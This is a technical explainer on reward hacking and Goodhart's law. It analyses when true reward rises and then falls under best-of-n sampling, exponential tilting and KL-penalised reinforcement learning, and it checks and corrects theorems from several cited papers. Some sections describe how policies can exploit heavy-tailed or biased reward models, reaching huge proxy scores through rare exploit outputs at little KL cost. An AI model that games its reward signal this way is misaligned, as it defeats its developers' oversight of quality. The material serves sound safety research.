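The ratio of covariance to variance is a regression coefficient, the slope of the best-fitting straight line when true reward is plotted against proxy reward for outputs of the current policy. The true reward turns down when this slope becomes negative. In the normal noise model the slope is k at every λ, so the true reward never turns down.

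This also explains why we can infer so little about the proxy from a square-root rise. For small λ, the true reward increases by about λ times its covariance with the proxy, while the KL divergence is about λ² times half the proxy's variance. The gain in true reward is therefore roughly proportional to d, the square root of the KL divergence. This holds for any proxy that covaries positively with the true reward under the base policy, whether or not the scores are normal, as long as the relevant averages are finite.

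The true reward can turn down only if the calibration curve Q falls somewhere, and this holds under tilting too. If Q never falls, then of two outputs drawn independently from the tilted policy, the one with the higher proxy reward has an expected true reward at least as high as the other's. The covariance of proxy and true reward is half the average product of the two outputs' differences in proxy reward and true reward, so it can't be negative.

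Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models reinforcement learning from human feedback as exponential tilting and argues that it can amplify errors in a learned reward that is misaligned with true quality. By the covariance formula, a slightly stronger tilt lowers true quality only if the current policy's higher-scoring outputs tend to have lower true quality.

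### A calibration curve that yields the fitted formula

If proxy scores are normally distributed and the calibration curve is quadratic, tilting gives exactly the formula d(α − βd) that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n data.

Let the proxy reward p be normally distributed under the base policy, with mean zero and variance v. Suppose that outputs with proxy reward p have an average true reward of ap − bp², where a and b are positive. The average true reward then rises with p up to p = a/(2b) and falls beyond it.

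As in the noise model, tilting moves the average of p to λv, leaves its variance at v and has a KL divergence of λ²v/2. In terms of d, the average of p is therefore d√(2v). The average of p² is the square of that average plus the variance, or 2vd² + v. The average true reward is then

a√(2v) × d − 2bv × d² − bv.

The last term is the base policy's average true reward. Subtracting it, so that the base policy averages zero as in the fitted formula, leaves

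d(α − βd), with α = a√(2v) and β = 2bv.

Here α reflects how quickly true reward rises with the score among typical outputs, and β reflects how quickly that rise turns into a fall. Noise can lower α by reducing a, but β is zero unless the calibration curve bends. This fits Gao and colleagues' conjecture that the two coefficients reflect different failures.

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the policy's average proxy reward is a/(2b), the same score at which the calibration curve peaks. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and v = 1, this score is about 3.5 standard deviations above the base policy's average, and only about one base-policy output in 5,000 scores higher. The downturn can therefore come from outputs that developers would almost never see in a few hundred samples from the base policy.

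The derivation does not fully explain the experiment. Tilting solves the reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty, but the derivation produces the formula fitted to best-of-n, while the one fitted to reinforcement learning contains log d. For best-of-n, the same calibration curve gives the formula only approximately. With α fixed at the value that matches the linear term, the coefficient on d² should be constant, but it grows by about 40% between n = 10 and n = 10,000.

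It is also unclear why a real calibration curve should be quadratic. Any smooth curve is close to a quadratic over a short enough range, but the range here is long. If proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-n at n = 60,000 has an average proxy reward more than four standard deviations above the base policy's. A more direct test would be to plot gold reward against proxy reward for base-policy outputs and see whether a quadratic fits.

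### Can the true reward turn more than once?

The June 2025 version of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* makes a stronger claim, presented as a theorem: for any bounded true reward, V(n) either moves in only one direction or has exactly one turning point. This would allow only four regimes, which the paper distinguishes by the slope of the calibration curve at its two ends.

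| Regime | Q at the lowest scores | Q at the highest scores | Predicted true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising | Rising | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| Late recovery ("reward grokking") | Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falling | Falling | Falls |

All four regimes are possible, but the theorem is false as stated. Suppose a proxy overrates long answers. Short, correct answers get middling scores, padded wrong answers score higher, long and correct answers score higher still, and the very highest scores go to endless repetition. As a simple version of this, let Q(u) be 1 between u = 0.4 and u = 0.6 and between u = 0.99 and u = 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The integral is then

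V(n) = 0.6ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.209 |
| 2 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.139 |
| 8 | 0.085 |
| 32 | 0.244 |
| 255 | 0.698 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 |

The true reward peaks at n = 2, reaches a low at n = 8, peaks again at n = 255 and then falls towards zero, so it has three turning points instead of one. The sudden jumps in Q do not cause the extra turning points, because smoothing the jumps very slightly would change V(n) only slightly and leave all three turning points in place.

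The proof seems to go wrong where it applies a theorem by Samuel Karlin to the slope of V(n). This slope is the average, over the winner's quantile u, of the true reward multiplied by 1/n + log u. The factor 1/n + log u is negative at low quantiles and positive at high ones, so the product changes sign at most once as u increases. Karlin's theorem implies that the average of a fixed function over the winner's quantile changes sign, as n grows, no more often than the function does as u increases. But the product is not a fixed function, because the quantile at which this factor changes sign rises with n.

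Karlin's theorem also preserves the order of the signs. If the step were valid, the slope of V(n) could change sign only from negative to positive, so the true reward could fall and then rise, but not rise and then fall. The argument would therefore rule out the reward hacking that the theorem is supposed to explain.

The test based on the ends of the curve can also fail when there is only one turning point. If Q rises linearly from 0 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 0.1, then falls linearly to 0 at u = 1, the test predicts reward hacking. But the true reward falls from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2 and keeps falling. The formula for V(n) peaks at a value of n below 1, where best-of-n does not exist.

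### How many turns the calibration curve allows

Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has no more turning points than the calibration curve Q. If the two have the same number, their peaks and dips also come in the same order. In the example with two bands of good outputs, Q rises, falls, rises and falls again, so it has three turning points, and V(n) also has three.

The argument is simplest for a calibration curve with a single peak at quantile u*. The gain from one more sample is the integral of uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u). Quantiles below u* contribute positive terms to this integral, and quantiles above it contribute negative ones. Dividing by u*ⁿ keeps the sign of the total and changes the weight on each quantile to (u/u*)ⁿ × (1 − u). This weight shrinks with n below the peak and grows with n above it, so once an extra sample stops helping, no later sample can help.

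For curves with more turning points, Gui and colleagues adapt the reasoning behind Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of positive roots of a polynomial by the number of sign changes among its coefficients. They treat n as continuous and count the values at which the gain from one more sample is zero. Suppose Q has three turning points, the last of them at quantile c. Dividing the gain by cⁿ doesn't move its zeros. Differentiating the result with respect to n multiplies the contribution from each quantile u by log(u/c), which is negative below c and positive above it.

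All the contributions below c therefore change sign, while those above c keep theirs. The stretches on either side of c had opposite signs and now have the same sign, so only two sign changes remain. After two more repetitions of this step, all the contributions have the same sign, so their sum can't be zero. A smooth function's derivative has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so each differentiation removes at most one zero. Since three differentiations leave no zeros, the original gain had at most three. The same steps work for any finite number of turning points.

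Tilting also gives a single-peaked true-reward curve when the calibration curve Q has a single peak. Such a Q can cross any level only by rising above it and then falling below it. Karlin's theorem applies because the function being averaged, Q minus that level, stays fixed as λ increases. The theorem implies that the true reward can't start above a level, fall below it and rise above it again, so it can't dip and recover.

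If the calibration curve has only one peak, a search for the best n can stop at the first n where an extra sample no longer helps. In the two-band example, stopping there would give a true reward of 0.22 at n = 2 and miss the 0.70 at n = 255. HedgeTune, an algorithm that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes for finding the peak, also relies on there being only one.

Averaging over prompts makes several turning points more likely. The best-of-n curve for a set of prompts depends on the average of their calibration curves. Gui and colleagues point out that this average can have several peaks even if each prompt's curve has only one, for example when easy prompts peak at lower quantiles than hard ones. The two-band curve could arise this way if the true reward were 2 in the lower band and zero elsewhere on half of the prompts, and 2 in the upper band and zero elsewhere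 on the other half.

### Calibration curves of real reward models

Gui and colleagues looked for falling calibration curves in a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt. They tested 13 trained reward models on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming. For each of the 65 pairs of model and task, they compared the share of correct answers in the top-scoring eighth with the share among all answers.

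The top eighth did worse than average in only six combinations, all on the programming task. One of the six, which used the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, showed the familiar rise and fall. Correctness peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). In three others, correctness fell from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

This comparison catches only severe failures, because a calibration curve can fall near the top and still stay above the average for all answers. The researchers also had only 32 answers per prompt, so they could not see what happens at scores that only one answer in a thousand reaches. The results suggest that downturns are uncommon at small n, but they provide little evidence about searches as large as those of Gao and colleagues.

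In another experiment, Gui and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the ranking. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, and the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored them. When the reward model received both question and answer, the 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. There was no statistically clear downturn up to n = 256.

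When the proxy received only the answer, the 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average. Correctness peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256 (95% interval: 3.2 to 8.8 points). When the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format, the top 1% again did better than average and there was no longer a clear downturn, so the missing question alone does not explain the earlier result. They regard the change in format as an important alternative explanation.

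## Which kinds of proxy error produce a plateau, a return to the start or a loss?

If a proxy's errors are independent of the true reward, the true reward can keep rising, level off or fall back to the base policy's average as optimization increases. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Under best-of-n, the true reward can't end up below the base policy's average, because for any given error a better output gets a higher score and is more likely to be selected. Optimization can leave the true reward lower than it started only if the errors depend on the true reward.

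### One score under three kinds of error

As before, the proxy reward is X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is the error. Suppose X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half of the base policy's answers are correct. An answer with proxy reward s is either correct with error s − 1 or wrong with error s, so the odds that it is correct are p(s − 1) to p(s), where p is the density of the errors.

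With normal errors of standard deviation 1, these odds are exp(s − 1/2) to 1 at a score of s. They are 33 to 1 at a score of 4 and grow without limit as the score rises.

Laplace errors have a density proportional to exp(−|t|/b), where b is the scale. With b = 1, an error of s is e times rarer than an error of s − 1 whenever s is at least 1. The odds that the answer is correct therefore stay at e to 1, so the probability levels off at 0.73.

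Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom also have a bell-shaped density, but it shrinks only like 1/t⁴ for large errors t. At a score of s, the odds are ((3 + s²)/(3 + (s − 1)²))² to 1. They peak at a score of about 2.3, where s² − s = 3, and then fall back towards even.

| Proxy reward | Chance correct, normal error | Chance correct, Laplace error | Chance correct, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
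| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 2.3 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A score of 100 requires an error of either 99 or 100. These errors are almost equally likely under the Student-t distribution, so the score is almost no evidence of whether the answer is correct.

For this Student-t example, Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-n performs best at n = 11, where about 72% of the selected answers are correct. That share falls to 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 52% at n = 100,000.

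### The three-way theorem for bounded rewards

The same three outcomes occur for any bounded true reward with independent errors, as Gui and colleagues prove. Their theorem uses the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls as the error t grows. For normal errors with standard deviation τ, this rate is t/τ². For Laplace errors it is always 1/b, and for Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom it is roughly (ν + 1)/t. Let L be the limit of the rate for very large errors. As n grows, the true reward under best-of-n approaches

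E[X exp(LX)] / E[exp(LX)],

where both averages are over the base policy.

| Limit L | Examples of error | Where the true reward ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Normal | The highest possible true reward |
| Positive and finite | Laplace, logistic | A plateau above the base policy's average |
| Zero | Student-t, Pareto, log-normal | The base policy's average |

The proof compares outputs with the same very high score s. An output with true reward r has an error of s − r, while an output with true reward 0 has an error of s. The ratio of the error density at s − r to the error density at s is the exponential of the fall in log density between those points. The true reward is bounded, so the interval between them has a limited length, and for large s the log density falls at a rate close to L throughout it. The ratio therefore approaches exp(Lr). If L is zero, every true reward keeps its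 original weight, and if L is infinite, the highest true reward outweighs all the others.

The limit equals the average true reward under exponential tilting by the true reward itself, with λ = L. So with Laplace errors of scale 1, unlimited best-of-n sampling achieves no more true reward than mild tilting (λ = 1) with a perfect proxy.

The true reward can approach its limit slowly as n grows. With normal errors and a binary true reward, the share of wrong answers shrinks more slowly than any power of n. With Student-t errors, the lead over the base policy shrinks like n to the power −1/ν, so the return to the start takes longest when the tails are only slightly heavy. Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually causes a return, because almost all extreme scores come from the heaviest-tailed errors, but the n required may be too large to reach in practice.

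This theorem describes only where the curve ends. For the path, Gui and colleagues show that the calibration curve never falls if the log density of the errors is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as t grows. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. If the errors don't meet it, the calibration curve falls somewhere for at least one binary true reward.

The main text of the paper treats violations of this condition as heavy tails, but that is too narrow. Suppose a reward model is nearly exact, except that it gives a random tenth of answers a bonus of 3 points for a formatting quirk unrelated to correctness. In the binary example, scores cluster near 0, 1, 3 and 4, and an answer that scores 3 is wrong. The true reward under best-of-n is then

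1 − 0.95ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ.

It rises from 0.50 to 0.80 at n = 4, dips to 0.74 at n = 13 and recovers to 0.99 at n = 100. So independent errors without heavy tails can still cause a temporary downturn.

### Weak and strong Goodhart's law

An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), tracks the correlation between proxy reward and true reward among the top-scoring outputs. It defines Goodhart's law as weak when this correlation falls to about zero, so that further optimization is useless, and as strong when the correlation becomes negative, so that further optimization is harmful.

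The explanation depends on how far an output's score overshoots a high threshold. Suppose true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and we keep only outputs that score at least 10. An output with a true reward of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and one with a true reward of 1 needs an error of at least 9. If the density of errors of size t shrinks like 1/t⁴, errors above a large value average about 1.5 times that value. Among the outputs we keep, those with a true reward of 0 then score 15 on average and those with a true reward of 1 score 14.5, so the highest scores tend to belong to worse outputs.

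With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same whatever the true reward, and the correlation is exactly zero. The true reward then reaches a plateau. If the errors and the true reward have the same standard deviation, the plateau is at 0.74, and if the errors have a tenth of that standard deviation, it is at 0.97. (The paper's own formula puts the plateau lower because it misstates the variance of the true reward, which is 1/12.)

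Optimization can still help when the correlation between proxy and true reward is near zero. When true rewards and errors are both normal, this correlation tends to zero among the top scorers, though very slowly, while their average true reward keeps rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyze log-normal errors analytically, so they used a numerical calculation, which they caution may be unreliable. In it, the true reward rose, fell and then rose to a new high. The second rise is probably spurious. For the error distribution they plotted, the log density is concave for errors below about 2.6 and convex above that, so the calibration curve should rise once and then fall. The three-way theorem also implies that the true reward eventually returns to the base policy's average.

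If the true reward has no upper limit, its tail also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the true reward and the errors follow power laws, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at extreme scores if the true reward has the heavier tail, and a harmful one if the errors do. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general versions for a policy that picks at random among outputs above a proxy threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the true reward to its base average. If the probability of large independent errors falls faster than any exponential, the true reward grows without limit.

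The proof of the first result considers three ways an output can pass a very high threshold: a huge error with an ordinary true reward, a huge true reward with an ordinary error, or fairly large values of both. When the errors have the heavier tail, the first case becomes far more likely than the other two. The true reward is ordinary in that case, so its average returns to the base average.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

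Best-of-n can only return something that appears among n samples. Reinforcement learning can in principle shift probability onto any output, so developers rely on the KL penalty to restrain it. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. For any target proxy reward and any nonzero KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

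Suppose the errors are Student-t, as in the binary example, and a policy behaves like the base policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces outputs with proxy rewards above one million. Its average proxy reward is about 1,500, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.03 nats. The true reward lies between 0 and 1, so changing 0.1% of the outputs can move its average by at most 0.001.

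In general, the proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most about c/t times log(1/q), where q is the base policy's probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed proxy, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t and the divergence does not vanish. A light-tailed true reward can't rise much when the divergence is so small, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error.

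A language model can represent such a policy. Kwa and colleagues choose the desired probabilities of complete texts, then use them to calculate the probability of each next token given the text before it.

Heavy tails also cause problems for exponential tilting. The average of exp(λ × proxy reward) is infinite for every positive λ, so the rescaling constant does not exist and the KL-penalized problem has no best policy. Real reward models have bounded scores, so a best policy does exist, but it may barely improve the true reward. For example, if we cut off the Student-t errors at 1,000, then by λ = 0.025 about nine in ten outputs score above 800 and the KL divergence is about 19 nats, but the true reward has only risen from 0.5 to 0.506. Best-of-n with n = 11 reaches a true reward of 0.72 at 1.5 nats.

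The paper's result for light tails is more encouraging. If the true reward and the errors are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty should make the true reward grow without limit. This is because the tilting weight exp(λ(X + Z)) is the product of exp(λX) and exp(λZ), so tilting acts on the true reward X and the error Z separately. For a given λ, the average true reward is therefore the same as with a perfect proxy, and the errors only add to the KL divergence.

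Under tilting, independent errors can flatten the curve of true reward against KL divergence but can't turn it downwards, because the covariance of proxy and true reward equals the variance of the true reward. In the example with the 3-point bonus, true reward dips under best-of-n but not under tilting.

The theorem needs a stronger condition than light tails, as Laplace errors show. For Laplace errors with a scale of 1, the rescaling constant is finite only for λ below 1. As λ approaches 1, the KL divergence grows without bound, but a normal true reward with variance σ² rises only to σ² above its starting average. The printed proof fails in this case because one step assumes the limit is infinite. The conclusion holds if both tails are lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are.

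### Would training find these policies?

The heavy-tail theorem proves that certain policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary KL-penalized training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, so the true reward could still improve. In the example above, the base policy produces a score above one million about once in 10¹⁸ outputs. An algorithm that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never produce one, unless learning from less extreme outputs gradually made such scores more likely.

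They expect more trouble when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. Suppose training can adjust the quality of ordinary outputs, how often the policy exploits the proxy and how extreme those exploits are. If exploits already supply most of the proxy reward, lowering the quality of the other outputs reduces that reward only slightly and leaves room for more extreme exploits at the same KL divergence. This is a conjecture based on a toy model, without proof that training behaves this way.

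### Errors that depend on the true reward

All of the reassuring results above assume independence, which is hard to defend. People worry about proxies mainly because a proxy that works on familiar outputs may fail on unfamiliar ones. An expert who reviews research proposals might make roughly random mistakes on ordinary proposals, but a proposal that skilfully manipulates the expert could get a top score because of its flaws. We have little reason to expect the expert's errors to be similar in the two cases.

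One defence of assuming independence is that it is the mild case, and heavy tails can make optimization useless even then. This is a fair defence of the negative results but not of the positive ones. The proof that high-scoring, low-KL policies exist does not need independence.

Kwa and colleagues give a simple example in which making a proxy more accurate for the best outputs stops selection from raising the true reward without limit. True rewards are normal with standard deviation 1. If the proxy had normal errors with standard deviation 2 for all outputs, selecting for extreme proxy scores would raise the true reward without limit. In the example, only outputs with true rewards between −1 and 1 have these errors, and the proxy is exact for the rest. Extreme scores then almost always come from large errors on middling outputs, so the true reward approaches a finite limit. The paper gives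 this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because normal errors still favour the best of the middling outputs.

Errors with unequal spread can also push the true reward below its starting point. Gui and colleagues prove this for a bounded true reward and normal errors whose standard deviation depends on the true reward. As n grows, the true reward of the best-of-n output converges to the value at which the errors are most spread out. If that value is low, the selected outputs end up worse than a random choice.

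Suppose half of all answers are correct, and that scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. An answer's chance of being correct peaks at 0.70 at a score of about 1.3, drops below one half at about 2.8 and is under 0.001 at a score of 6. At extreme scores, the log density of a normal distribution is dominated by its term in s², where s is the score. That term depends on the standard deviation but not the mean, so the wider distribution has the higher density there even if its mean is lower.

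Gui and colleagues also simulated this effect with true rewards uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, and errors that were largest for the worst outputs. With a correlation of 0.5 between proxy and true reward, the true reward peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at n = 512, to below zero, the average for a random choice. Even with a correlation of 0.8 and a pairwise accuracy of 83%, it peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.60. When the errors were largest for the best outputs instead, the true reward was highest at n = 512 in every simulation.

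*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. As n grows, the probability that the correct answer wins approaches one, zero or, in a borderline case, a value in between. Whatever this limit is, going from one sample to two helps exactly when a random correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a random wrong one. A reward model can therefore do well on a test of pairwise accuracy and still select wrong answers at large n.

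For normal scores, the rise and fall occurs when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger standard deviation. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25 for wrong ones, the formula gives an n of about 3,000. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 reduces this to 7. The formula gives only a rough scale, and Yano and colleagues note that its result is not the best n. In the first case, if half of all answers are correct, the true reward peaks at about 0.74 around n = 30 and falls to about 0.63 by n = 3,000.

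### How the coupling of goal and error matters

Errors can also cause unlimited loss even when they average zero and have the same variance at every level of true reward. In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, such errors have heavier tails when the true reward is lower. Because true rewards have no lower limit in this example, selecting for ever higher proxy scores drives the average true reward towards minus infinity.

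Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two further kinds of dependence. In one, true reward and error are jointly normal. With a as the variance of the true reward, b as the variance of the error and c as their covariance, each extra point of proxy reward brings

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

points of true reward. When c is zero, this is the fraction k from the simple noise model. When c = −b, it is exactly 1, because the error is then independent of the proxy reward and high scores need no correction.

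They conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when the tails are light, but this relies on their assumption that a is larger than b. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so optimization reduces the true reward from the first step. If the variables are jointly normal, the true reward can't rise and then fall, because the fraction is the same at every score. Normal errors of unequal size can produce that pattern, so light tails alone do not guarantee that dependence leaves the outcome unchanged.

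In their other case, true rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and outputs with low true rewards tend to have very large errors. Overall, the errors follow a power law. As the proxy threshold rises, the average true reward of the outputs above it falls to zero, its lowest possible value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word "strong" only when the true reward falls to its minimum. In the 2024 paper, the strong law could describe a true reward that merely returned to its starting average.

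They also report that lighter-tailed errors make the true reward decline faster. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because they measure optimization by the proxy threshold. At a threshold of 100, with errors of scale 1, the true reward is about 0.0001 if the error density shrinks like 1/t³ and about 0.000001 if it shrinks like 1/t⁴. But an output is also about 100 times less likely to reach that threshold in the second case. If we instead keep the top 1 in 10,000 outputs, the average true reward is about 0.0001 in both cases. In this construction, changing the tail only stretches the errors and barely affects which outputs rank highest. The true reward falls because large errors are linked to low true reward.

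### What the tails of real reward models look like

Early measurements showed little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, both open models that are now several generations old. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. The result was less clear for 30,000 strings of random tokens, whose scores had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution.

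They also searched for token strings with very high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, and the base model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of proxy reward but diverge from the base model by over 13 nats of KL. The theorem describes enormous gains with very little KL divergence, and this search found nothing similar, though a better one might have found higher scores.

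These tests measured the distribution of scores, not of errors, and 16,000 samples are too few to measure one-in-a-million outputs. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, it would be hard to explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, although the reward models in those experiments may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

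Simulations confirm that the theory matters at practical values of n when its assumptions hold. Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of true-reward distribution, error distribution and correlation, with n up to 512. With uniform true rewards, Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom led to a downturn at all six correlations tested, while normal and Laplace errors never led to a clear one. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at n = 512, and its eventual return to the start lay beyond that point.

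A higher correlation between proxy and true reward delayed the downturn and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the subsequent fall from 0.50 to 0.30.

Real reward models failed less often. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model and found six failures, all in programming. It is unclear whether heavy tails or unequal errors caused them, because 32 answers per prompt are too few to estimate the shape of the tails. Yano and colleagues report that scores from real reward models were consistent with the regimes their theory predicts.

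Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores alone could identify the cases in which using fewer samples would yield more correct answers. It did no better than guessing, while pairwise accuracy and the correctness of the top-scoring answers both identified these cases well. This fits the theory, because a wide tail of scores is harmful only if wrong answers fill it. It also limits what we can conclude from tests that used only scores, such as those on Starling.

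The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid code, define the requested function and include documentation. The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the top-scoring eighth of programs was correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

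## How does the geometry of a decision process make true reward rise and then fall?

True reward can rise and then fall even when the proxy contains no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this using the geometry of sequential decisions. Roughly, a proxy agrees with the true reward about some parts of an agent's behaviour and disagrees about others. Optimization changes all of these parts at once, and at first the improvements where the two rewards agree can outweigh the harm where they disagree. But those improvements have a limit, and once the agent reaches it, further optimization makes only the harmful changes.

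### Policies as points in a polytope

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. For a robot crossing a building, the state might be its position and the action its next move. The agent receives a reward for each action in each state, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

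The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often it takes each action a in each state s, with later occasions discounted in the same way:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t).

Suppose there is one state, γ is 0.9, and the policy takes the first of two actions 70% of the time. The discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the occupancy measure is (7, 3). If the first action earns 1 and the second earns nothing, the policy's discounted total is 7. For any policy, the total is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward. It is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure. (Some papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), multiply the frequencies by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1.)

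Only some lists of numbers are possible occupancy measures, because an agent can't act in a state more often than it arrives there. For every state s′,

Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ τ(s, a, s′) × η(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and τ(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The frequencies also can't be negative. Linear equations and inequalities like these define a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S| × |A| frequencies and |S| equations, which leaves |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions.

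The corners of the polytope are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. On a face, the policy never takes some particular action in some particular state. Every point inside also corresponds to a policy, because dividing η(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the probability of action a there. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of 1 − γ, which would stop the probabilities from summing to 1.)

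### The angle between two rewards

A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, so it is a vector in the same space as the occupancy measures. Part of this vector may have no effect on how policies rank. For example, if every policy visits a state equally often, adding 10 to all the rewards in that state raises every policy's total by the same amount.

Karwowski and colleagues remove such parts by projecting the proxy and true reward vectors onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. The projected angle θ between the resulting vectors is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

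Inside the polytope, the proxy reward rises fastest along its own projected vector. For each unit moved in this direction, the true reward changes by the length of the true reward's projected vector times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two projected vectors. So if θ is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too.

### What happens at the first face

Steepest ascent moves in the available direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If it starts inside the polytope, it goes straight until it reaches a face. It can't leave the polytope, so it turns and follows the proxy's projection onto that face. After the turn, the true reward may keep rising or start to fall.

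A unit square can stand in for the polytope. Apart from scale, it is the right shape for a process with two states and two actions in each, if the agent spends equal time in both states whatever it does. Most real polytopes have slanted faces and far more dimensions. Let x be the probability of the first action in state 1, and y the probability of the first action in state 2.

Suppose the proxy reward is 2x + y, the true reward is 2x − y, and the starting point is (0.5, 0.5). Both rewards increase with x, but increasing y raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The angle θ between their vectors, (2, 1) and (2, −1), has cosine 3/5, so θ is about 53 degrees.

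Steepest ascent moves in direction (2, 1) and reaches the right-hand side of the square at (1, 0.75). The true reward has risen from 0.5 to 1.25. x is a probability and can't go above 1, so only y can still raise the proxy reward. The path turns straight up to (1, 1), where the proxy reward has its maximum of 3 and the true reward has dropped to 1.0. The plot of true reward against distance has a kink at (1, 0.75).

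Whether the true reward falls after the turn depends partly on the angle at which the path meets the face. Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can fall only if θ is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the face, which is about 27 degrees in the square. A larger θ doesn't guarantee a fall, as two variations on the example show.

| Proxy vector | True reward vector | Angle θ | True reward at the start | At the first face | At the end |
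|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 53° | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | 53° | 1.30 | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| (1, 2) | (3, −1) | 82° | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

If the true reward is (0.4, 2.2), the proxy and the angle are the same as before, but raising y is now good and the true reward never falls. The researchers' blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that someone who sees only the proxy can't tell these two situations apart. With the proxy (1, 2) and the true reward (3, −1), the angle is much larger, yet the true reward keeps rising. Here y reaches its limit first, so the harmful change stops while x can still increase.

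### Why later turns are riskier

Steepest ascent usually passes several faces before it reaches the proxy's maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases from one straight stretch to the next. In the square, this gain drops from 2.24 to 1.

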